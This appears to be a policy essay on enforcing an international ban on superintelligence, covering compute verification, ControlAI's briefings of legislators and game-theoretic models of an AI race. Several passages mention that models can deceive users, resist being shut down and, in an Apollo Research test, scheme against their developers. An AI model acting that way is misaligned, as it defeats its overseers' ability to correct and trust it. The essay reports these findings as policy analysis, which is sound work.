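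These figures describe a world without a ban, and a ban might slow the improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It needed about six times less computation than an older design in a very small experiment, and 26 times less in one 30 times larger. If most progress works this way, a cap on computation would also limit much of the benefit from better methods. But the largest of these experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, so applying the result to modern models requires a long extrapolation. Ho also thinks better data may explain much of the improvement, and developers could keep improving their data under a cap.

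### Old chips, copied models and small sites

Under the draft, inspectors would start with the largest clusters of existing chips. They would take charge of clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day and those above 100 by the hundredth. The remaining clusters could take two years. This would cover most of the world's AI chips quickly, because most of them are in a few large data centres. But the danger depends on the number of chips that stay hidden, not their share of the total. If a state gathered just 1% of the roughly one million untraced chips in one place, it could reach the draft's training limit in little more than a day. Chips typically wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so this problem would shrink if inspectors kept new chips from replacing them. Meanwhile, better training methods would make each surviving chip more useful.

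Inspectors could look for chips running open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but they couldn't look for the models themselves, because a copy is an ordinary computer file. These models can also reduce the computation needed for new training, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a larger one. In one early case Ho describes, the small model kept 97% of the original's abilities and took 3% of the computation. Counting only the new training toward a limit would greatly understate what such a developer could achieve. Every stronger model that companies release before a ban begins will widen this gap.

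The possibility of spreading training across many small sites is a reason to track chips instead of buildings. Scher and Thiergart warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips each could together carry out a large training run, and that inspectors may need to monitor even fairly small sites. Chip records would help most against this kind of training, because a group that buys thousands of chips leaves a trail of purchases even if no single site stands out. The records would not help find chips bought on the black market, and the draft relies on police stings and informers for those.

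Running a model at scale is harder to control than training one, because most of the checks above deliberately allow it. A data centre answering customers' questions could have much the same power use and network traffic as one using thousands of copies of a model to do forbidden AI research. AI companies already screen conversations for dangerous uses such as making biological weapons. Inspectors could ask for similar screening, but they would have to read or automatically analyse what people were doing with the models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that better software cuts the cost of running open-weight models by a factor of about 3.2 each year. At that rate, the same chips could do about 33 times as much of the same work after three years.

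### Research by a few people

The draft also restricts research, because better methods weaken every limit on chips. Methods can also improve suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A discovery like that could make a register of large clusters obsolete before governments could update it.

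The draft proposes checking on researchers. American and Chinese officials would interview them, track where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. Governments could keep track of that many people. They could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. Inspectors could also find evidence in the monitored training runs, where an unfamiliar method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

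The objection that nobody can verify such a ban is hard to answer, and the people who wrote the draft concede much of it. Scher calls verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Researchers don't need a factory to develop a new idea, and a few people could test it on ordinary computers in experiments too small for anyone to monitor. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Interviews work only if people tell the truth. AI systems that can do research would mean fewer people need to keep a secret.

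The ban could still slow research even if some people broke it without being caught. Most scientists want to publish, get funding and obey the law, so a ban would end most open work on more capable AI. A secret team would also struggle to learn which ideas work at a large scale if it could run only small experiments. These effects might delay superintelligence by several years, but they would not give one government confidence that another had no secret team. Yudkowsky and Soares accept on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a monitoring regime cannot last forever.

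### Comparison with nuclear inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already does much of what a ban on superintelligence would require. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has moved material. Inspectors could similarly count and seal AI chips. Like nuclear material, chips are expensive, hard to make and available from only a few suppliers. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet inspectors also spent years outside each other's former missile factories, where they could weigh departing vehicles and sometimes x-ray them.

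Inspectors also need outside help. Intelligence from member states helped the IAEA uncover undeclared nuclear work in Iran and North Korea. MIRI's draft would likewise depend on spying. Unlike the nuclear treaties, it would also protect whistleblowers, including by offering asylum to them and their families.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in other ways. A country that wants to turn reactor fuel into a bomb has to process it in specialised plants, but a data centre can switch from permitted to forbidden work by loading different software. The amount of nuclear material needed for a bomb stays about the same, while the computation needed for a given AI model keeps falling. Private companies own most AI chips and earn large profits from them, so inspectors would be examining trade secrets as well as state secrets. Scher argues that one difference favours a ban, because nuclear weapons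 give their owner an advantage, while an uncontrolled superintelligence would also threaten the country that built it. That threat reduces the temptation to cheat only if leaders believe they could not control a superintelligence.

Arms negotiators have sometimes chosen not to ban what they could not check. The 1963 test-ban treaty allowed underground nuclear explosions because they were difficult to detect. An AI agreement could likewise allow small-scale research, but that research might undermine the limits that inspectors could verify.

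### Responding to a violation

A country that suspected cheating would first ask the accused country for an explanation. Under MIRI's draft, the accused country would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it, half as long as the chemical weapons treaty allows. The United States and China would run the agreement's council. If they agreed that there had been a violation, the council could order closer monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions. It could also recommend cyberattacks or military strikes, which the draft allows as a last resort.

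Even this timetable may be too slow, because a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could finish a forbidden training run well before the deadline for an answer. Its owner could then copy the finished model to another country before anyone destroyed the data centre. Sanctions could discourage a long project that needed many training runs, but they take months or years to hurt and could not undo a single successful run.

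Force has slowed weapons programmes before. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a cyberweapon reportedly made by the United States and Israel that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Large registered data centres would be easier targets than buried centrifuges. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, and a strike on a Chinese or American data centre could start a nuclear war.

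Weak evidence adds to this danger. If harmless computing can look like training in power readings, a government might attack a country that had kept its promises. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties' approval to shut down chips remotely, which would guard against mistakes and abuse but also let a violator's allies delay a response. For the United States and China, a threat to leave the agreement and resume development may be more credible than a threat to attack. It could deter cheating without a war, but carrying it out would restart the race.

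## Briefing lawmakers

Before governments can negotiate a ban, enough lawmakers have to know what superintelligence is. ControlAI has tried to tell them one at a time, and by March 2026 its staff of fewer than 15 had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries. Its founder, Miotti, posting as Andrea (2026), argues that countries will make the real sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence only if their leaders are convinced of the danger.

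Leticia García Martínez, an economist by training, leads the group's work with British legislators and has published two accounts of it. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) covers the meetings up to mid-May 2025, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* continues to February 2026. By then she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to legislators in person and the rest to their staff. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords and 22% sat in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. These are a campaigner's accounts of her own work, so they are good evidence of what legislators asked her but weaker evidence of how far she changed their minds.

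### Getting a meeting

ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament when it started. García Martínez first looked for legislators with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she began writing to MPs who had never heard of her. More of them agreed to meet than she had expected. When they did not answer, she wrote again, often several times, because MPs receive so much email that whether they reply can depend on which message is at the top of the inbox. Nobody got angry about the repeated emails, and a few thanked her. At the end of each meeting, she asked whether a colleague might be interested.

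A briefing usually lasted 45 minutes, with two people from ControlAI. Legislators who accept an invitation to one are probably more curious about AI than those who ignore it, so her results may not hold for the rest of Parliament.

### What legislators knew and asked

In the first account, García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the legislators were only somewhat familiar with AI. Most had used ChatGPT occasionally, such as for help with a speech. Their staff knew slightly more, but one staffer told her ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Models have improved greatly since early 2025, but someone who was disappointed then may not have tried them again. Many legislators were surprised to learn that models can deceive users or resist being shut down without being programmed to.

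They welcomed the chance to ask basic questions, and some raised objections that ControlAI came to expect.

| What legislators said or assumed | ControlAI's answer |
|---|---|
| AI executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors | Independent scientists give the same warning, and some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to speak out |
| A company's board would stop a dangerous project | Boards do not always prevent harm |
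| We cannot even get suicide videos off the internet | That is a reason to act before the technology is released |
| An AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme | It only has to work out that its developer's plan is not the best way to reach its own goals |

The answer about suicide videos is the weakest of these. It shows that acting early is better than late, but it gives a legislator who doubts that governments can control technology companies no new reason to think governments could enforce a ban.

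Party made little difference to how politicians reacted, although García Martínez had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to differ. Their reactions depended more on whether they had studied computing, had worked on another problem that requires countries to cooperate, or had a child working in the technology industry.

### What persuaded them

García Martínez found that she could not simply tell people AI might cause human extinction, because they would ask her to prove it and she lacked the authority. Instead, she showed them the one-sentence statement from 2023 and its list of signatories. Legislators read the names of Nobel laureates and heads of AI companies, and some remarked that even Bill Gates had signed. She could then explain why these people were worried. She also quoted Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, who had said in early 2025 that losing control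 of advanced AI "would be catastrophic".

The list proves that many well-informed people take the danger seriously, but they could be wrong, and the list leaves out experts such as Yann LeCun who think they are. A legislator with 45 minutes and no technical training can do little more than decide whom to trust.

Comparisons with other industries also worked well. Engineers have to show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies have to run trials before they sell a medicine, which suggests that AI developers should face similar requirements. García Martínez kept these examples short because the conversation could easily drift from AI to bridges. The comparisons support licensing more directly than a ban, because governments allow bridges and medicines once someone has shown they are safe.

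She used a 2024 study by the safety lab Apollo Research as evidence that models can misbehave. The study found that frontier models could scheme against their developers in tests. She also brought newspaper articles, which legislators often asked to keep, and opinion polls helped with some of them.

Legislators also needed arguments they could repeat, since a constituent or journalist might ask why they had signed. García Martínez therefore avoided technical detail and relied on phrases such as "AI is grown, not built". She kept about 80% of her presentation the same between meetings and experimented with the rest. Staffers were the safest audience for new arguments, since they asked more questions and told her frankly what they had not understood.

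### Why some stayed silent

By May 2025, one in three of the legislators García Martínez had met had publicly supported ControlAI's statement. Those who declined did not always say why. British legislators are usually too polite to tell a visitor that they find her argument weak, so she judged their interest by what they did afterwards, such as introducing her to a colleague.

Fear of ridicule was probably one reason. The first MPs and staffers to see ControlAI's statement told the group that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". The first supporters were the hardest to win, because they had no colleagues to point to and speaking out seemed riskier. García Martínez admits that she sometimes thought the critics were right.

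Lack of time was a more ordinary obstacle. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom mainly help constituents. Members of the devolved legislatures have two to four, and some peers have none. Hardly any of these offices can spare a person to study AI, and if a staffer who has learned the subject leaves, the office has to start again.

AI also competes with problems that a legislator can do something about. An MP who hears that a village needs more buses knows whom to call. Superintelligence seems distant, and no single MP can stop it. One legislator interrupted García Martínez to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" She now suggests specific next steps much earlier in the meeting. Even dramatic news may not get politicians' attention. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who supports the campaign, was amazed at how far she had to scroll to find reports of the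 July break-in at Hugging Face, as she told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

### Washington and Ottawa

Knowledge was just as patchy in the United States, according to an advocate writing as Mass_Driver, whom García Martínez quotes. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices, some of them belonging to Judiciary Committee members, were surprised that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. Two months later, a member of the House did not know that people cannot simply read a language model's workings. The director of another member's district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. Mass_Driver chose these stories to argue that the field needs more advocates, so they may not be typical, and they predate AI becoming such prominent news.

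Over about nine months, ControlAI's American staff, equivalent to 1.2 full-time people, met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices, about one in six. In most of these offices, the member will have learned only what a staffer chose to pass on, whereas nine in ten of García Martínez's British briefings were with the legislators themselves.

ControlAI says that a single employee in Canada, the AI researcher Samuel Buteau, briefed more than 120 MPs and senators, over a quarter of Parliament, in just over nine months. Witnesses from the group also testified to four parliamentary committees.

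The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2025), an official transcript, shows how little time such a hearing allows. On December 1, 2025, the ethics committee questioned Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy also advised ControlAI, which Alfour had helped found. Each had about five minutes to speak. Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, start negotiating an international prohibition and prevent its development on Canadian soil. Alfour ran out of time as he was about to explain what Canada could do at home.

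One MP said that earlier witnesses had held "very wide-ranging opinions", some stressing the dangers of AI and others its benefits. He raised the main objection to a national ban, that other countries would pull ahead if Canada slowed down. The chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to reply, and cut him off after he said that stopping would not hurt Canada because no country could control a superintelligence. Another MP, who called the witnesses' comments "very disturbing", asked what a government institute should measure and whether worldwide rules could avert the risks.

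The Canadian House of Commons' *Evidence* (2026) records that the same committee heard from Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, in February. In April a committee of the Senate of Canada questioned Leahy, by then ControlAI's director for the United States, alongside a law professor who said Canada needed to update its laws to address AI. The House industry committee held its last meeting on AI in June and planned to report in the autumn, according to Giuliani, a student volunteer with the disarmament group Mines Action Canada. The committee's hearings also covered autonomous weapons and public trust. A hearing puts the argument on the public record and reaches many legislators at once, but a private briefing gives them far more time to ask questions.

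### Comparing the British campaign with others

In 2026, a writer called lgonza and a co-author assessed how quickly ControlAI had won support in Britain. They counted 125 signatories by May 5, after what they describe as sixteen months of work by about three full-time advisers. Of these signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, almost equally in the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not yet supporters when they met ControlAI later signed.

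The two assessors disclose a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that some ControlAI staff helped found and that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The assessors conclude that giving ControlAI more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk, so the choices behind their figures deserve a close look.

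The assessors compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The yearly rates below divide each total by the campaign's length.

| Campaign | Support it won | Time | Supporters a year | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 legislators | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 1 year | 87 | 3–5 |
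| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| Conservative Environment Network | More than 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate policies | About 50 signatories | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informally |
| Results UK, on international development | More than 375 members of parliamentary groups | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |
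| Palestine Solidarity Campaign pledge | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | Not comparable | 1–3 |
| Greenpeace's Climate Vote | 223,737 voters | 1 year | Not comparable | Unknown |

On these figures, ControlAI was among the fastest, and it started with fewer advantages. The People's Pledge had seasoned political insiders and a sympathetic press, Boris Johnson signed it within ten days, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. The assessors could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction from AI by the time ControlAI began. The eight campaigns they compared with ControlAI were all fairly successful, which makes its ranking more impressive.

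The ranking changes if one counts only MPs. ControlAI had about 47, or 35 a year. Zero Hour, which the assessors consider its closest equivalent, won 192 in five and a half years, also 35 a year. The People's Pledge won 87 in one year. Counting from September 2024, when García Martínez says she began briefing legislators, would also cut ControlAI's overall rate from 94 supporters a year to about 75.

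The claim that ControlAI used its staff unusually well is also uncertain. It won about 31 supporters a year for each adviser. Zero Hour's figure was 45 if it had one person working on Parliament and 22 if it had two, and the assessors do not know which. The campaigns also asked for different things. An MP risks little by joining a pro-environment group, but could lose votes by supporting a controversial law.

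The assessors acknowledge that signatures are not laws and that some legislators might have become worried about AI without a briefing. But the Big Ask campaign led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge campaign contributed to the 2016 referendum. By May, ControlAI's work had led to two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment, and the British bill followed in September.

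### How long a majority would take

A majority of the House of Commons is 326 of its 650 members. If 47 MPs signed in 16 months, the campaign gained about 2.9 a month. At that pace, reaching a majority would take another 279 signatures and almost eight years from May 2026, until the spring of 2034.

ControlAI replies that support compounds. García Martínez says the number of supporters grew slowly and steadily from about 10 to 40 or 50, after which each new one took less effort to win. Supporters introduced her to colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and politicians felt safer once people they trusted had signed. If the number of supporting MPs doubled every year from 47, it would pass 326 in less than three years.

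Some of the evidence fits this account. The share of legislators who signed after a meeting rose from about a third to nearly half. At a rate of 48.5%, 160 meetings would produce only about 78 signatures, so dozens of supporters probably signed by email or before their meeting began. The assessors credit constituents' emails with only five to ten of these supporters, so colleagues may have influenced some of the others.

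But the total did not grow faster. ControlAI passed 100 supporters around December 2025, after gaining about eight a month, and then took roughly five months to add the next 25. At the end of July, Ahmed still put the number at "more than 125". The advisers may have turned to drafting legislation and organising debates, or the most receptive politicians may have already signed. An election due by 2029 will also remove some supporters. The Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's support is safer in one respect, because it comes from several parties.

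A campaign may not need signatures from a majority of MPs, because once ministers adopt a proposal they can usually get their own MPs to vote for it. For example, the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the Big Ask campaign began. Even if 326 MPs signed a general statement, they might not all vote for a ban.

### What the signatories agreed to

The British statement cites the 2023 warning about extinction and says that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". But it calls only for binding regulation, so a legislator who wants nothing more than compulsory safety tests could sign it.

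People often describe these signatures as support for something more specific than what was signed. In the Lords debate on January 29, 2026, Lord Clement-Jones said that more than 100 parliamentarians backed ControlAI's campaign and that its proposals included banning the deliberate development of superintelligence. Both points were true, but the signatories had not endorsed a ban by signing. Berger told Ahmed that success for her would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, "guardrails", and serious investment in British AI.

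The same debate shows how far concern about superintelligence can be from support for stopping it. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, ten peers spoke before the minister. Five of them favoured a moratorium or prohibition, including Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster, who both thanked ControlAI for its help. The other five had doubts:

- Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under President Trump.
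- Lord Tarassenko had consulted colleagues at two British AI institutes and concluded that it would be unenforceable. He listed four leading experts who disagreed about how soon superintelligence might arrive, and wanted a commission to consult them.
- Lord Patel said that moratoriums do not work, and preferred regulation in cooperation with other countries.
- Lord Markham feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would get there first if the West tied its own hands.
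- Lord Stevenson wanted AI regulated but hoped the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

Most of the doubters accepted that superintelligence could be dangerous but questioned whether a moratorium could work, so more briefings on the danger would probably not have changed their minds. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, described the government's research on keeping AI under control but did not commit to seeking a moratorium.

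ControlAI says it used the statement to start conversations with legislators, then argued for a ban as they came to understand the issue. A critic could object that this lets a campaign collect support for a mild request and use it to promote a stronger one. The September letter to the prime minister is better evidence of support for a ban, because it explicitly asked for one. More than 70 MPs and peers signed it, compared with the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May. Foster was among them, as Stan reported, but the two lists may not overlap completely.

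ControlAI's Canadian statement does ask for a prohibition. It has a little over 30 named supporters from more than 120 briefings, a lower rate than in Britain. The stronger request may have put people off, or the newer campaign may have had less time. One supporter, an MP, signed on behalf of the whole Bloc Québécois group in the Commons, so counts of signatures can also understate support.

### Whether to begin with extinction

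Campaigners disagree about whether to open with extinction. ControlAI thinks it must be honest about the worst outcome, and García Martínez advises others never to change their message to please an audience. Her results show that mentioning extinction does not stop British legislators from signing, but ControlAI did not test a different argument on some of them, so it is unclear whether extinction works better than another opening.

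Researchers have made such comparisons with the public, and existential risk came last of six themes. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs came first and children also did well. People aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk slightly higher, in fourth place.

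Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three reasons: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to care about a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They also discuss an apparent exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war. They say its audience had grown up with images of Hiroshima, and many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, warnings about AI could become more persuasive after people have seen it do serious damage.

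A larger British experiment had a similar result. Social Change Lab, which studies social movements, had sought money to test eight versions of its material, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. Its trial of 3,467 adults, published in March 2026, measured how willing people were to act after reading about different harms from AI. Environmental damage scored 100 on the trial's index, and human extinction scored 14, the lowest of all. Job losses scored 58, so the best alternative to warning about extinction may differ between countries.

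Neither study tested legislators, who have more time to question the person making the argument and can see who else has signed. The American test also ranked messages only against each other, so its results can't be used to estimate how many people an extinction message would move, and picking a message in a survey is much easier than contacting a politician. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the common worry that talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms. In experiments with 10,800 Americans and Britons, they found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms.

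A campaign could therefore talk to voters about jobs or children and to legislators about extinction. This might raise more public pressure, but that pressure could lead to retraining schemes or age limits for chatbots instead of a ban. García Martínez would also object to giving different audiences different reasons.

People also disagree about how much to ask for. In a discussion of *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, one commenter was glad that ControlAI had stopped campaigning on deepfakes, but was still unsure whether calling openly for a moratorium does more good than seeking better safety tests and support for Britain's AI Security Institute. ControlAI's British statement combined the two approaches by pairing a frightening warning with a moderate request. The results don't show whether the warning or the request persuaded people to sign.

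### The companies' access to ministers

AI companies made their own case to the government throughout the British campaign. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies in official disclosures for October 2024 to December 2025. ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers. The science and technology department held 314 of the industry's meetings, around five a week, and industry voices there outnumbered all others by 8.7 to 1.

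The assessors point out that the comparison is not quite fair, because companies concentrate on ministers and ControlAI on ordinary members of Parliament. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies, and many of these meetings may have been about investment or public services rather than safety rules. But 530 is a minimum, because British disclosures leave out informal conversations and meetings with MPs or ministers' political advisers.

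In the United States, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, by Mass_Driver's count. Many of them must have worked on other subjects, since Amazon and Meta have plenty of business outside AI. García Martínez cites plans by technology companies and investors to spend up to $200 million before the 2026 midterm elections to unseat politicians who did not sufficiently support AI development. A member of Congress who worries about superintelligence would have to weigh the risk of being targeted against the benefit of speaking out.

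Several British legislators told García Martínez that technology firms often lobbied them about AI's benefits and that it was refreshing to hear about the risks. Ministers have had fewer chances to hear about those risks, though ControlAI did brief the prime minister's office. The government controls most of the time Parliament spends on new laws, so one minister who opposes a ban can do more to stop it than dozens of backbenchers can to advance it.

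## Whether leaders who understood the danger would agree to a ban

An international ban would depend on a few heads of government, above all the American and Chinese presidents. Yudkowsky and Soares think these leaders would find the decision easy if they understood the danger. Their answer to *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on their book's website, begins "Not if they understand the threat." They argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, so any leader who understood this would sign a treaty out of fear for their own life.

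Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of North Korea, which broke international law to get nuclear weapons but has never used one against an enemy, because its leaders know that nobody would win a nuclear war. But those leaders also knew how dangerous the weapons were when they built them. A weapon can be useful to own even if using it would be suicidal. Yudkowsky and Soares think that merely building a superintelligence would be suicidal, but a leader who saw it as one more weapon to own would conclude from North Korea's example that it was worth building despite the danger.

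The claim that leaders who understood the danger would agree to a ban also depends on what counts as understanding. Yann LeCun knows the argument that superintelligence is dangerous and is not persuaded by it. If every leader who hears that argument and rejects it counts as not having understood, the claim is true by definition. It is more useful to ask what a leader would have to believe, and how strongly, to support a ban.

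| Belief | What a leader who doubts it might do |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence is near | Leave the problem to a successor |
| Nobody can control it with known methods | Pay for safety research and carry on |
| The winner of a race would die too | Try to win |
| Rival leaders believe all this as well | Race, in case they are already racing |
| Inspectors could catch a cheat | Refuse to sign, or sign and keep a secret project |

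A leader who fully understood the danger of AI could still doubt that rival governments share that fear, or that inspectors would catch them cheating, because these are judgements about other governments.

### A game between two countries

Suppose two equally advanced countries each decide whether to keep a ban or race. Each country scores the possible outcomes like this:

- 0 if both keep the ban
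- +20 if it wins the race and controls the superintelligence
- −10 if its rival wins and controls the superintelligence
- −100 if there is a catastrophe, which destroys both countries

A country that races alone always wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. The probability of catastrophe, *p*, is the same whether one country races or both do. The scores are only illustrative.

If both countries race and avoid a catastrophe, each expects 5 points, the average of +20 and −10. The expected value of a mutual race is therefore 5(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 5 − 105*p*. Both countries are better off with a ban when this is negative, which happens when *p* is above about 4.8%. A leader who thought extinction ten times worse, at −1,000, would prefer the ban when *p* is above 0.5%.

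But a ban that both countries prefer may still collapse. A country that races while its rival keeps the ban expects a payoff of 20(1 − *p*) − 100*p*, or 20 − 120*p*, which is positive until *p* reaches 16.7%. Between 4.8% and 16.7%, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers a ban to a race but would gain by cheating. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in this range, where AI has a 95% chance of bringing its creator great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. They concede that some country might be reckless enough to take that bet, but they think the real odds are far worse.

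Above 16.7%, cheating no longer pays. This table shows what a country can expect when the risk is 20%.

| | Rival keeps the ban | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country keeps the ban | 0 | −28 |
| Country races | −4 | −16 |

A country should keep the ban if its rival does. If the rival races to build superintelligence, the country should race too, because staying out would not prevent a catastrophe and would give up any chance of winning. This is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only if neither leaves to chase a hare.

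At a 20% risk, a leader should keep the ban only if they are more than 75% sure that the rival will keep it too. At exactly 75%, keeping it is worth a quarter of −28, or −7, the same as racing. Two leaders who were each 60% sure the other would keep it would both race and lose 16 points each, although both wanted the ban and neither wanted to cheat. Each would then see the other racing and conclude that their doubt had been justified.

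| Chance of catastrophe | Expected score if both race | Does cheating pay? | Confidence in the rival needed to keep the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | +2.9 | Yes | No amount is enough |
| 10% | −5.5 | Yes | No amount is enough |
| 20% | −16 | No | 75% |
| 30% | −26.5 | No | 40% |
| 50% | −47.5 | No | 16% |
| 90% | −89.5 | No | 2% |

A leader who was as nearly certain of the danger as Yudkowsky and Soares argue we should be would need hardly any trust to agree to a ban, so their claim is close to correct for leaders who fully agree with them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. A leader who accepted either figure would prefer a ban to a race but would still be tempted to cheat.

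### How doubts change the decision

Doubt about timing matters because a ban imposes burdens from the first day. Suppose each country loses 2 points to inspections and lost business, and a leader sees only a one-in-ten chance that a race would produce superintelligence while they are in office. At a 20% risk, that chance reduces the leader's expected loss from a mutual race from 16 points to 1.6, which is less than the 2 points lost under a ban.

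A leader may also trust their own engineers more than the rival's. If racing alone carried only a 5% risk, it would be worth 14 points to them, and they would break a ban that the rival kept. An American president who accepted Amodei's view that people can build this technology safely could easily reason this way.

Others may think defeat is nearly as bad as death. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that some officials might take the gamble if they must "risk omnicide or lose". If losing to a rival also scored −100, a leader facing a 20% risk would need to be 92% sure of the rival instead of 75%.

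Inspections help because they reduce the need for trust. Suppose inspectors have a 50% chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other country to rejoin the race on equal terms. At a 20% risk, the confidence a leader needs that the other country will comply then falls from 75% to about 38%. At a 10% risk, a country would gain by cheating if there were no inspections, but it no longer gains once the chance of being caught exceeds 59%.

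Staying out of a race might also make it safer, because the remaining country would have no competitor and could take more care. If the risk were 50% with two countries racing and 30% with one, a country would lose 37 points on average by staying out and 47.5 by joining, so a frightened leader would stop even without a treaty.

Published models reach similar conclusions. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and ask how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the benefit of winning safely, before a state will pause. One case is a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states that are fairly sure what it takes to win. In their formulas, each state will keep a mutual pause only if a catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. A state will pause while its rival races only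 if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these figures, whether a state pauses depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. If the states are less sure what it takes to win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2.

When one country is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, but the other may see a chance to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues therefore show that a moratorium can be in both states' interests, but not that it usually will be. In their model, a country that pauses can still win safely later, which makes a pause easier to accept than a lasting ban. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

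Other models are less encouraging. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that cooperation would bring the United States and China the most economic growth, but that they sabotage each other when they interact only once. *Competitively irresponsible* (2025) models several countries and finds that the preferences of the most reckless one alone determine which level of restriction can last. If that is right, campaigners would gain little by frightening leaders who are already worried, and would have to persuade the least worried leader among those whose countries could build superintelligence.

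### What leaders did with the atomic bomb

Leaders who learn about a dangerous technology may decide to build it first. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, in which he warned that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and hinted that Germany was interested in them. Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium, and by 1942 the United States was building the bomb in the Manhattan Project.

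Fear of a German bomb helped to drive the Manhattan Project, even though the work seemed to carry a risk for everyone. Physicists worried until the first test, in July 1945, that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, according to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022). The project continued after Germany surrendered, two months before the test.

The letter is an imperfect precedent, because Einstein asked Roosevelt to support the research, not to stop it. A closer precedent is from 1944, when Niels Bohr, one of the world's best physicists, warned Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, that a secret bomb would lead to an arms race. He urged them to approach the Soviet Union about international control before the weapon was ready. They valued their lead more than his warning, and that September they decided to keep the project secret and ordered enquiries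 into Bohr's activities. Those who warn about superintelligence, however, argue that a lead is worthless because the developers would lose control of the system, a danger Bohr did not attribute to the bomb.

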